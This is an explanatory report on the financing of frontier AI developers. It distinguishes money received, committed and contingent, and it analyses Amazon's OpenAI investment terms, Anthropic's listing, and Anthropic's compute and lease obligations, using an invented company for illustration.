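# How frontier AI developers are funded and how long their money would last

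## Who pays for frontier AI, and how to read the figures

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Training these models and running them for customers both take enormous numbers of specialised chips in data centres. The industry calls this computing power "compute". Developers pay for it with investors' money, customers' fees, loans and credit from suppliers. At the newer companies, fees have not yet covered costs. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI division of SpaceX have each lost more money than they have made, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026). Who covers the shortfall depends largely on who owns the developer.

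### Three funding positions

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI leaders founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models, are independent. Neither has a parent company to cover a shortfall, so both have to keep raising money from outside investors. OpenAI is still private. It sells shares to chosen investors in negotiated rounds and does not plan to list on a stock exchange before 2027. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. A listed company can sell more shares to the public when it needs cash, but its share price changes every trading day and it has to publish regular accounts. Anthropic also still relies on other technology companies. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an analysis of filings and company statements, lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as both investors in Anthropic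 and sellers of its compute.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, sits inside SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. SpaceX listed in June 2026 and sold $75 billion of shares. Its other businesses bring in money, but not enough to make xAI's position like that of a Google division: SpaceX had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025 and a net loss of $4.9 billion. So xAI has a parent, and the parent leans on its own shareholders.

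Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta develops its models in-house. Both companies fund AI with profits from advertising and other established businesses, so they don't have to close a funding round before training their next model. But those profits are under strain. Alphabet spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in a single quarter (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions a Google plan to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout. Amazon and Microsoft are harder to classify because they train their own models and also finance and supply independent developers.

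Smaller and Chinese developers are funded in the same ways. Mistral in France and Moonshot AI in China, which makes the Kimi models, have sold shares to private investors. Alibaba pays for its Qwen models out of its large e-commerce and cloud business. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early work. Zhipu and MiniMax, also Chinese, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The private companies among them publish little about their finances, so most of the detailed evidence is about the large American firms.

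### Where money comes from, and four ways to count a loss

An invented developer makes the terms easier to follow. Call it Lantern, and take its first year.

Lantern sells new shares to investors for $100 million. This is equity funding, so the investors own part of the company and Lantern never has to pay them back. If their $100 million buys a fifth of the shares, the price implies that the whole company is worth $500 million, which reports of funding rounds call the "post-money valuation". That figure is a price for all the shares together, not the amount Lantern has in the bank.

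Another investor puts in $50 million through a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares later on terms agreed in advance. A bank lends $30 million as ordinary debt, which Lantern must repay with interest however the business does. Customers pay $40 million to use the model, which counts as revenue. A cloud company lets Lantern use $20 million of compute this year and pay for it next year. This supplier credit delays a payment but brings in no cash.

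Lantern's costs include $30 million in salaries and another $10 million in shares given to staff. It uses $70 million of compute, paying for $50 million and taking the rest on credit. It buys servers for $25 million, and its accountants spread that cost over five years at $5 million a year. Interest comes to $3 million. The company has also become more valuable, so the shares the noteholder will get are worth $170 million instead of $50 million. Accountants can record the $120 million difference as a loss to Lantern, although no money leaves the company.

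| Measure | Calculation, in millions of dollars | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | Revenue minus the cost of running the business: 40 − 30 − 10 − 70 − 5 | 75 |
| Net loss | Operating loss plus interest and the charge on the note: 75 + 3 + 120 | 198 |
| Cash from operations | Cash from customers minus cash paid for salaries, compute and interest: 40 − 30 − 50 − 3 | −43 |
| Free cash flow | Cash from operations minus spending on equipment: −43 − 25 | −68 |

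Cash burn is how much more cash a company pays out than its business brings in, before any new funding. Accounting rules do not define it, and some companies leave out spending on equipment. Lantern's burn is $68 million, which is its free cash flow with the sign reversed. Lantern raised $180 million from its investors and its bank, so it ends the year with $112 million in cash, though it still owes the cloud company $20 million and the bank $30 million. Its net loss of $198 million is more than it raised, so that figure alone would wrongly suggest that it had run out of money.

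Anthropic's real accounts show the same pattern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports from the company's prospectus that it made a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Of that, $72.4 billion was a charge for the increased value of its convertible notes. The operating loss was $693 million, and operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, could therefore call the company profitable while Ortutay called it unprofitable under standard accounting rules, without either being wrong about the numbers. The $3.9 billion is not free cash flow, though, because it doesn't subtract spending on equipment. The increase in value that added to Anthropic's loss was also a gain for its investors. Amazon marked up its Anthropic preferred stock by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter, which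 brought Anthropic no cash either.

Operating results can also mislead, though less seriously. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the swing to $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme, both listed in the amended prospectus. Without the non-cash charges, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

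Run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, needs the same care. If Lantern's customers paid $6 million in December, its run-rate is $72 million, although it earned $40 million in the year. Anthropic announced in May 2026 that its run-rate had passed $47 billion; its actual revenue for the six months to June was $16.3 billion. When a business is growing that fast, the run-rate may well be the better guide to the coming year, but it is a projection of revenue the company has not yet earned.

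### Received, committed, contingent; spent, owed, optional

Most confusion about AI funding comes from adding together sums that have different standing. Six categories are enough to keep them apart.

| | Has happened | Must happen | May happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money coming in | **Received:** the investor has paid | **Committed:** a contract binds the investor to pay at a set time, with only ordinary closing steps left | **Contingent:** the investor will owe the money, or may choose to pay it, only if a stated event happens |
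| Money going out | **Spent:** the developer has paid | **Owed:** the developer has a bill to settle or a binding contract to buy | **Optional:** the developer can still decline or cancel |

Suppose in its second year Lantern signs up a new investor for $100 million: $40 million at once, $20 million on 1 July, and $40 million if Lantern lists on a stock exchange. It also signs a five-year contract for $300 million of compute, with an option to buy $200 million more. The newspapers report a $100 million investment and a $500 million compute deal. Lantern has received $40 million, with another $20 million committed and $40 million contingent on the listing. It owes $300 million for compute over five years and does not have to buy the other $200 million.

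Money "owed" for compute can mean an unpaid bill for compute already used or a promise to buy compute in later years. The largest published figure, about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases for Anthropic, is nearly all the second kind. It is spread over about two decades, with about $70 billion due in the next 12 months. Some announced spending can also be cancelled. According to SpaceX's June prospectus, Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but after the first three months the contract allows termination on 90 days' notice. From then on, only about $3.75 billion is committed at any one time.

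### What "raised", "invested" and "committed" can mean

On 31 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a post whose headline said that it "raises $122 billion" and whose first sentence said that it had closed a round with "$122 billion in committed capital". Neither phrase meant that OpenAI had received the money. Amazon, one of the main investors, had announced that it "will invest $50 billion", with $15 billion at the start and $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes a filing in which Amazon called the $35 billion the "Commitment Amount", but Amazon had to pay it only once OpenAI met certain milestones or listed in the United States. Until then, Amazon could choose to pay early but didn't have to. The contingent $35 billion was more than a quarter of the round.

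By early August Amazon had paid the whole sum, so none of it was still contingent, according to *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (Drecksler, 2026), a short newsletter item that cites a securities filing. Any figure for contingent funding therefore needs a date.

Adding up announcements can also overstate how much a developer has raised. Anthropic's $65 billion round of May 2026 included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, so adding the round to those earlier promises counts the $15 billion twice. The total for a share offering can likewise exceed what the company receives. Anthropic's offering came to $81 billion, but existing shareholders sold about 24 million of the 980 million shares, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company receives nothing from such sales. At $83 a share, roughly $79.4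 billion went to Anthropic before fees and about $2 billion to the sellers.

The amount a company has raised also doesn't show how much it has left. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus before the listing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

"Committed" is the most misleading of these words because it can describe either money that a developer expects from an investor or money that the developer has promised to spend. Microsoft committed $13 billion in funding to OpenAI. It had paid $11.6 billion of that by September 2025, according to a filing quoted in the newsletter Deep Quarry, and $11.8 billion by March 2026, according to a post on bubbles.town. TechBriefly's *OpenAI commitment drives Microsoft's future contracts to record $625 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed to buy an additional $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services.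 Microsoft counts that promise among its future contracted sales. A reference to "$263 billion in commitments between Microsoft and OpenAI" would be accurate, but it would hide that OpenAI had promised to pay about 19 times as much as it was to receive.

### How fast the sums have grown

When OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015, its backers announced $1 billion in commitments, but it received about $130 million in donations. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) lists later rounds of $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion, $40 billion in March 2025 at $300 billion, and $122 billion in March 2026 at $852 billion. The announced size of a round grew about 18-fold in a year and a half, although the announcements combine money already received, money committed and money that depends on conditions.

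The stock market then became the main source of funding. SpaceX's $75 billion listing in June 2026 was the largest on record until Anthropic's $81 billion listing in November. A later report, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), puts Anthropic's total above $100 billion without explaining the difference. The underwriting banks' option to buy extra shares might account for part of it. SpaceX's banks had a similar option worth 15% of the offering, but an option of that proportion would bring Anthropic's total to only about $94 billion.

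OpenAI's latest round breaks the pattern. The company cut its target from about $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and investors had reportedly promised about $11 billion by the start of November, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). The round was still open a month later.

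## What investors have paid, promised and made conditional

Whether contingent money reaches a developer depends on what triggers the payment, who can stop it, how long the promise lasts and what a court could do if the investor refused to pay. Contracts set these terms, and developers and investors keep most of those contracts private. Amazon's agreement with OpenAI is the best exception. Amazon published the text in February 2026, with some passages blacked out, because listed American companies have to report major agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator.

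### How Amazon's contract with OpenAI worked

Amazon had to pay the first instalment of $15 billion on 31 March 2026, subject to closing conditions, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the SEC. A separate letter, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), covered the other $35 billion. The exact sum was $34,999,999,447.98 for 50,895,254 shares, or about $687.69 each, the same price as in the first instalment.

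Amazon's right to pay early was effectively a call option. At any time before OpenAI listed, Amazon could buy some or all of the remaining shares at the price already set, $687.69. It could still have paid that price if the shares had risen to $1,000, and if they had fallen to $400, it could have waited to see whether anything forced it to buy. Investors with these terms tend to pay when a developer is doing well and hold back when it is in trouble, so the developer can't count on the money in a bad year.

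OpenAI had some protection, because two events would oblige Amazon to buy every remaining share. One was a "Mandatory Funding Event", a term whose definition Amazon blacked out. OpenAI had two business days to notify Amazon of the event, and Amazon then had five business days to pay. While the companies were still negotiating, The Information reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI either listing or reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI on a par with human abilities. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) later referred to a technological milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a sign that AGI was not the trigger. The comment doesn't settle whether it was, because it is about deals that end at AGI, and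 this milestone would have released money.

The other event was a planned stock market listing. Before listing in the United States, a company files a registration document called a Form S-1, and it can submit a confidential draft first. Once OpenAI had submitted its draft and intended to go ahead, it had to send Amazon a "Public Listing Notice". Amazon's payment then fell due four weeks after the notice or five business days after OpenAI filed the document publicly, whichever was later. For example, if OpenAI had sent the notice on 1 March 2027 and filed publicly on 15 March, Amazon would have had to pay on 29 March. Filing publicly on 1 April instead would have moved the due date to 8 April.

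The letter puts this trigger before the listing, although Amazon's summary for the SEC put it at the listing's completion. OpenAI had to send its notice at least six weeks before it expected to list, so Amazon would normally have paid before the shares began trading. The published text required OpenAI to have a serious plan to list and to make a public filing, but it did not require the listing to succeed. The $35 billion therefore depended less on the stock market than "contingent on an IPO" (initial public offering) suggests, though the blacked-out passages may contain other conditions.

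Even after a trigger, Amazon could refuse to pay if certain closing conditions were not met. OpenAI's statements about itself in the contract had to remain true in all important respects, and its chief executive or finance chief had to sign a certificate saying so. Regulators had to give any approvals the purchase needed. Amazon could also refuse if OpenAI had agreed to sell itself or was in bankruptcy or similar proceedings. Amazon could waive any of these conditions.

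Two more conditions are blacked out, one about the companies' commercial agreements and the other about an undefined "Specified Event". Other clauses suggest how the second one worked. OpenAI had to report a Specified Event within two business days of its senior managers learning of it. If such an event was under way when payment fell due, Amazon could delay paying until it ended. If the event began before a listing and was still going on 12 months afterwards, Amazon no longer had to pay.

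The whole promise was set to expire on 31 December 2028. It would also have ended at once if either company validly terminated their Joint Collaboration Agreement, a separate contract under which Amazon's cloud business offers services built on OpenAI's models. A dispute about a product could therefore have cost OpenAI $35 billion of funding. The companies have not published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell how easily either could have left it.

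If Amazon had refused to pay, OpenAI could have asked a Delaware court to order it to complete the purchase, a remedy known as specific performance. Amazon's parent company guaranteed the debts of the subsidiary that signed the letter, so OpenAI could have pursued the parent if the subsidiary had no money. But except in cases of fraud or wilful misconduct, the letter capped the damages either side could recover at the unpaid part of the $35 billion. It also ruled out claims against Amazon for lost profits. OpenAI could therefore have won the investment it was owed, but not in time to cover the next month's bills, and generally without compensation for what it lost while waiting.

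### Why Amazon paid before it had to

None of these protections was used. Amazon's first-quarter accounts, which Calcbench quoted, record the $15 billion payment. Amazon then invested $13.7 billion of the remaining $35 billion between April and June and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, a Chinese news report on Amazon's 31 July quarterly filing. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* covers the same filing.

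OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had recently submitted a confidential S-1, but added that "it may be a while" before it listed, as AllMind records. The confidential draft did not oblige Amazon to pay, so it does not by itself explain the timing. Amazon's obligation required a notice to Amazon and, later, a public filing.

The size of the payments also suggests that Amazon bought the shares by choice. Either trigger would have required it to buy all the remaining shares at once, apart from any that the law stopped it from buying. Amazon instead bought about two-fifths in one quarter and the rest in the next, which fits its right to buy early much better. 张, in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, relays a *Financial Times* report that neither trigger had occurred.

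A purely financial investor would have had good reason to wait, because the price was fixed until the end of 2028 and waiting would have shown whether OpenAI was worth it. But Amazon also sells computing power to OpenAI, wants more developers to use its Trainium chips and wants to offer OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers. Until April, Microsoft had nearly exclusive rights to sell OpenAI's technology through the cloud, and it had reportedly considered legal action over the Amazon deal. The Next Web reported that Microsoft then gave up its exclusivity and that Amazon announced one day later that it would sell OpenAI's models. Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after that change, according to *Financial Times* sources cited by 张.

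So the most important condition may have been that a third company, Microsoft, had to make concessions, which the published contract doesn't mention. The blacked-out condition on commercial agreements may have dealt with Microsoft's rights, but nobody outside the companies can check. The early payment is also weak evidence of how reliable contingent funding is in general, because Amazon paid when OpenAI could still command a valuation of $852 billion and when paying helped Amazon's own cloud business.

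### The rest of OpenAI's round

OpenAI announced $110 billion of its funding round in February: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. These investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. Other investors brought the total to $122 billion by 31 March, and adding that to $730 billion gives the published valuation of $852 billion. The valuation therefore included $35 billion from Amazon that OpenAI had not yet received.

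The table below sorts the round by the standing of each part, in billions of dollars.

| Part of the round | At the close, 31 March 2026 | After Amazon's last payment, 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first tranche | 15 received | 15 received |
| Amazon, second tranche | 35 contingent | 35 received |
| Nvidia | 30 committed | 30 committed or received |
| SoftBank | 30 committed | 30 committed or received |
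| Other investors | 12 committed | 12 committed or received |
| Total | 15 received, 72 committed, 35 contingent | 50 received, 72 committed or received |

The entries for Amazon rest on its securities filings, and the others are less certain. IFR (2026), a publication about capital markets, wrote that Amazon would invest "up to" $50 billion but gave Nvidia's and SoftBank's investments as flat sums of $30 billion each, which is a reason to class those two as committed. Bloomberg wrote on 1 April that Nvidia and SoftBank each "put in" $30 billion, but journalists use that phrase for both signed promises and payments. Without payment dates, there is too little evidence to class the money as received. If either company was paying in instalments, some of the $60 billion could still have been unpaid months after the investments were reported.

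Some of Nvidia's $30 billion may also have been contingent. IFR described the investment as part of a deal in which OpenAI promised to buy more Nvidia chips, and Nvidia may have been able to withhold money if OpenAI bought fewer than planned. The smaller investors' contracts are private, so some of their money may have been contingent too. The $72 billion is therefore the most that OpenAI could count as committed at the close.

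### What became of Nvidia's $100 billion

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion, in steps, as OpenAI brought new data centres full of Nvidia's chips into use. A letter of intent generally doesn't oblige either company to complete the deal. This one left the investment itself for a later contract, so the $100 billion was never as firm as Nvidia's later $30 billion.

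The negotiations stalled. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares, and OpenAI agreed to use about five gigawatts' worth of Nvidia's newest systems. *OpenAI Secures $110 Billion From Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle, presents this as a firmer version of the earlier, non-binding $100 billion plan. But another Particle summary, citing Reuters, says it was unclear whether the $30 billion replaced the $100 billion or was in addition to it.

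The difference hardly matters for OpenAI's finances. Nvidia had no duty to pay the $100 billion, so it was never committed capital. It barely qualified as contingent capital, because the companies had not settled the conditions under which Nvidia would owe it. Anyone who added the two announcements together would have counted $130 billion from Nvidia to OpenAI, but a firm agreement covered at most $30 billion of that.

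### Amazon's facility for Anthropic

In April 2026 Amazon promised Anthropic up to $20 billion through a facility, an arrangement that lets a company draw money in stages. None of it was available at first. Portions become available as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of computing capacity, so when Anthropic can draw the money depends on how quickly Amazon builds and equips data centres.

Anthropic has to pay for computing power as it uses it, so each delivery of chips adds to its costs, but the same delivery can also unlock funding. If Amazon falls behind on construction, Anthropic has to wait for both the chips and the money.

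The approach of a stock market listing would have forced Amazon to pay under its contract with OpenAI, whereas a listing by Anthropic means that its facility expires 30 months later. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, so the facility should close in May 2029. If Anthropic draws on the facility now, it would issue ordinary shares to Amazon instead of the convertible notes it would have issued before the listing. A draw would therefore add nothing to Anthropic's debts but would reduce existing shareholders' stake in the company.

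A cap on Amazon's stake in Anthropic also limits draws made after the listing, but Amazon has not published the percentage. If Amazon pays roughly the market price, $15 billion buys about 1% of a company worth $1.5 trillion but 3% of one worth $500 billion. If Anthropic's share price fell, the same draw would therefore take Amazon closer to its cap, and the cap could block a draw when Anthropic was having trouble raising money elsewhere.

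Amazon's report for the quarter to 30 June, quoted by AllMind, puts the amount left in the facility at $15.0 billion. The facility had shrunk by $5 billion because Amazon invested in Anthropic separately in May and the terms deducted that investment, not because Anthropic had drawn the money in the way just described. Amazon invested under an option to put up to $5 billion into Anthropic's later funding rounds, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors study of what other companies' filings reveal about Anthropic.

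Anthropic counted this $5 billion among the "previously committed investments" in its May round, but Amazon reported it in its accounts as an option it had exercised. The money was contingent until Amazon decided to invest it, because Anthropic could not have required it to.

By 30 June Amazon had paid Anthropic $18 billion: $8 billion for convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and $5 billion in each of the two 2026 rounds. Another $15 billion remained in the facility, so Amazon had promised at most $33 billion in total.

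### The "up to" sums from Microsoft, Nvidia and Google

In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia announced that Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, alongside a contract for Anthropic to buy Microsoft's cloud services. These amounts are maximums and don't show how much either investor must pay or when. Three months later, GeekWire nevertheless wrote that Microsoft had invested $5 billion in Anthropic in 2025.

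Anthropic has only partly disclosed how much of Microsoft and Nvidia's $15 billion it has received. Its $30 billion round in February 2026 included "a portion" of that money, and the May round may have included more. The May round included $15 billion that cloud companies had promised earlier, but Anthropic named only Amazon's $5 billion. Microsoft could have supplied some of the other $10 billion, but so could Google.

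Google also had the right, under a March 2026 agreement, to buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing price in a private sale alongside the public offering. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that any purchase would reduce the amount available under a linked financing agreement between the two companies, so the two sums overlap. The prospectus of 26 October described the option but recorded no purchase.

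The following table covers these promises to Anthropic, again in billions of dollars. It leaves out Google's other investments.

| Investor | Announced maximum | Received | Committed | Contingent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, at 30 June 2026 | 33 | 18 | None known | 15, as Amazon delivers computing capacity |
| Microsoft and Nvidia, after the February 2026 round | 15 (5 and 10) | An unpublished portion | Unknown | Up to the whole remainder, on unpublished terms |
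| Google's share option, at 26 October 2026 | 10 | None recorded | None | 10, if Google chose to buy |

The "committed" column is nearly empty because, apart from a possible share of the Microsoft and Nvidia money, none of these investors is known to have owed Anthropic a fixed sum on a fixed date. That mattered less after the November listing raised about $79 billion before fees, five times what was left in Amazon's facility.

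### Who controls the conditions

A developer can meet some of these conditions through its own decisions. OpenAI could prepare a listing, send Amazon the notice and file publicly. It could also keep its statements to investors accurate and turn down offers to buy the company. Investors in its 2025 round made part of their money conditional on a change to OpenAI's corporate structure, which its managers could at least plan for. A developer has less control over a technical milestone, because it can choose what to research and how much to spend but can't guarantee a breakthrough by a certain date.

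Other conditions are up to the investor. Amazon chose when to use its early right to buy OpenAI's shares, and Google could choose whether to buy Anthropic's. Amazon also controls much of the construction that opens its facility for Anthropic, although shortages of chips or electricity could delay it. A developer estimating how long its cash would last in a bad year should leave out any money that an investor can decide not to pay.

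Markets affect nearly all of these terms, including those not tied to a share price. OpenAI had the right to file for a listing in a weak market, but it might not have wanted to sell shares at a low price. Google's option at the listing price was attractive only if Google expected the shares to hold their value. Regulators and rivals can also affect the terms, as Microsoft did in April.

Many of the conditions depend on investors' confidence, so they are likely to go unmet at the same time. A sharp fall in the value of AI companies would give investors with options a reason to wait, make a listing less appealing and bring Amazon closer to its ownership cap at Anthropic. It would also make new rounds harder to fill, and OpenAI had already cut the target for its autumn round without such a fall. A developer with $15 billion of contingent money from each of three investors therefore can't assume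 that two will still pay if the third refuses.

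## What developers have promised to pay

Investors can delay or refuse much of the money that developers hope to receive, but developers have far less freedom over what they have promised to pay. Anthropic has signed contracts and leases worth about $900.9 billion, mostly for computing power and the buildings and electricity it requires. It must pay some of this even if its customers leave. It can cancel other parts with 90 days' notice, and it will owe some only if a supplier builds a data centre.

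Anthropic's obligations are the best documented because it had to describe them in the prospectus for its listing. It filed the first public version on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November.

### When Anthropic's payments fall due

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the 10 November amendment schedules $70.7 billion for the 12 months after 30 September 2026, $451.6 billion (including that $70.7 billion) before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The table splits the total into periods that don't overlap.

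| Period | Amount, in billions of dollars | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39 billion a year at that pace. Its signed contracts imply spending nearly twice that yearly amount in the first year and about three times that amount in each of the next three years. The average for 2031 to 2045 is probably misleading, because Anthropic's largest cloud contracts end by 2036. Most of the money for those years is likely to be due early on, with mainly buildings and power left to pay for at the end.

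### Cloud contracts with a minimum

Take-or-pay contracts, which require the buyer to pay for reserved capacity even if it goes unused, are the hardest promises to escape. Lantern, the invented developer, signed a five-year contract for $300 million of compute. If the contract is take-or-pay and Lantern needs only $225 million of compute, it still owes the other $75 million, known as a true-up payment, and gets no extra compute for it.

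Anthropic has contracts of this kind with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The contracts require minimum spending "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. The next table uses figures from the 2 November amendment. Sean (2026) converts these figures into yearly averages in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

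| Supplier | Minimum, in billions of dollars | Period | Average per year | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | 16.5 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Amazon | 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | 11.0 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | 44.9 | November 2026 to mid-2033 | 6.7 | If Microsoft does the same, or for any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |

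The three minimums add up to $276.2 billion, about 31% of everything Anthropic had signed for by then. A fall in demand doesn't release Anthropic from any of them. But as Sean points out, the suppliers earn the money only as they build and deliver the capacity, and Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving late.

A minimum gives the supplier a legal right to payment, but Zinner notes that it doesn't guarantee Anthropic will have the money when the bill is due.

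### Leases that have not begun, and 20 years of power

At 30 June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, in addition to its cloud contracts (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). The leases cover chips and buildings that the owners have not yet made available, so Anthropic pays no rent on them for now. American accounting rules put a lease on the tenant's balance sheet only once the tenant can use the asset. Anthropic's recorded debts therefore exclude these leases.

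Capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, is also a poor guide to what a developer has promised to pay. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while its leases that had not yet begun were worth more than 660 times as much. A company like Alphabet buys its own servers, so its capital expenditure includes the cost straight away. When Anthropic rents servers, another company buys them and Anthropic pays over the following years.

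Anthropic has begun to take on more of this work itself through its Anthropic Direct programme. Partners find the land, power and buildings and run the sites, and Anthropic leases the chips inside them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Anthropic tries to secure the buildings early but put off ordering chips until its "specific compute needs are more certain", according to the prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Waiting makes sense because chips improve every year and an early order might leave the company with outdated ones.

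Some of the power contracts last 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases. Cape Fear Advisors found a 20-year lease in the filings of TeraWulf, a data-centre company. It covers about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky, with delivery during 2027 and 2028. A site like that will need new chips several times before the lease ends. The long term protects Anthropic if electricity stays scarce, but Anthropic could still be paying for the site in the 2040s.

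### Contracts that either side can end

Anthropic's largest flexible contract is with SpaceX. Anthropic has now agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over periods that run into 2029. The price rises to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. The terms in SpaceX's June prospectus, $1.25 billion a month with a right to give notice after three months, are out of date. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares them with the terms Anthropic published in October.

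Either company can end either of the two agreements on 90 days' notice, but neither can give notice on the first until January 2027 or on the second until March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice on both as soon as it could, the first would end by early April and the second by the end of May. From the start of December until then, it would pay less than $19 billion of the $120.5 billion. If it stayed, it would be committed at any time to about 90 days' fees, or $9.3 billion.

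SpaceX also has the right to leave the agreement, so Anthropic could lose a large block of compute at three months' notice while demand was high. Cape Fear Advisors point out that this could happen before much of the capacity meant to replace it is ready. Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. A few days later, SpaceX told the SEC that it could "easily" move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models.

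Other contracts depend on whether a supplier can deliver. Nscale and Lambda, two smaller companies that rent out AI computing, have agreed to provide capacity that they still have to finance or house. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to find the money, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda lapses if Lambda can't lease the building it needs. The commitment to AMD, a chipmaker, depends on the parties agreeing on prices and financing, among other things.

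In its 2 November amendment, Anthropic said that about $213.8 billion of its $895.4 billion in arrangements could already be ended by someone or still depended on conditions like these. The other $681.6 billion, or 76%, was neither cancellable at that point nor subject to such conditions. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a lower share of 70%, or $441 billion of the $630 billion in seven contracts described in the first filing.

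The 76% may overstate how firmly Anthropic is bound. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due by September 2027, enough to pay SpaceX's full fee for about six weeks. The $213.8 billion therefore probably leaves out most of the SpaceX contract, perhaps because neither party could give notice on it when Anthropic did the count. They can start giving notice in January.

However, $65.5 billion of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic then expected to pay within 12 months fell outside the conditional group. If money became tight in early 2027, dropping the contracts with Nscale or Lambda would save very little that year, and ending the SpaceX agreements would save much more.

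### Why the published totals differ

Within four weeks, journalists and analysts published totals for what Anthropic has promised to pay that ranged from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. They were mostly counting different things. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gave two totals, one with leased chips and one without. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, worked from a draft of the prospectus a few days before Anthropic published it.

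| Total, in billions of dollars | Given by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 475 | Kahn, 26 October | Cloud contracts only |
| 542 to 567 | Forlini, 26 October | $417 billion of deals that start in 2026 and 2027, plus later capacity |
| 630 | Tully, 27 October | Seven service contracts and equipment leases |
| 750 | Parekh, 21 October | The draft's contracts, plus up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
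| 750 | Kahn, 26 October | Cloud contracts and chip leases |
| 895.4 | Rijo, from the 2 November amendment | All purchase commitments and leases signed by then |
| 900.9 | EconoTimes, from the 10 November amendment | The same, updated |

Kahn's $475 billion includes $389.9 billion for four suppliers, the exact sum of $114.5 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon, $44.9 billion for Microsoft and $120.5 billion for SpaceX. The SpaceX figure is a maximum and the other three are minimums, so the sum isn't a minimum, although Kahn writes that Anthropic committed "at least" that much. Nscale and Lambda make up the other $85 billion or so.

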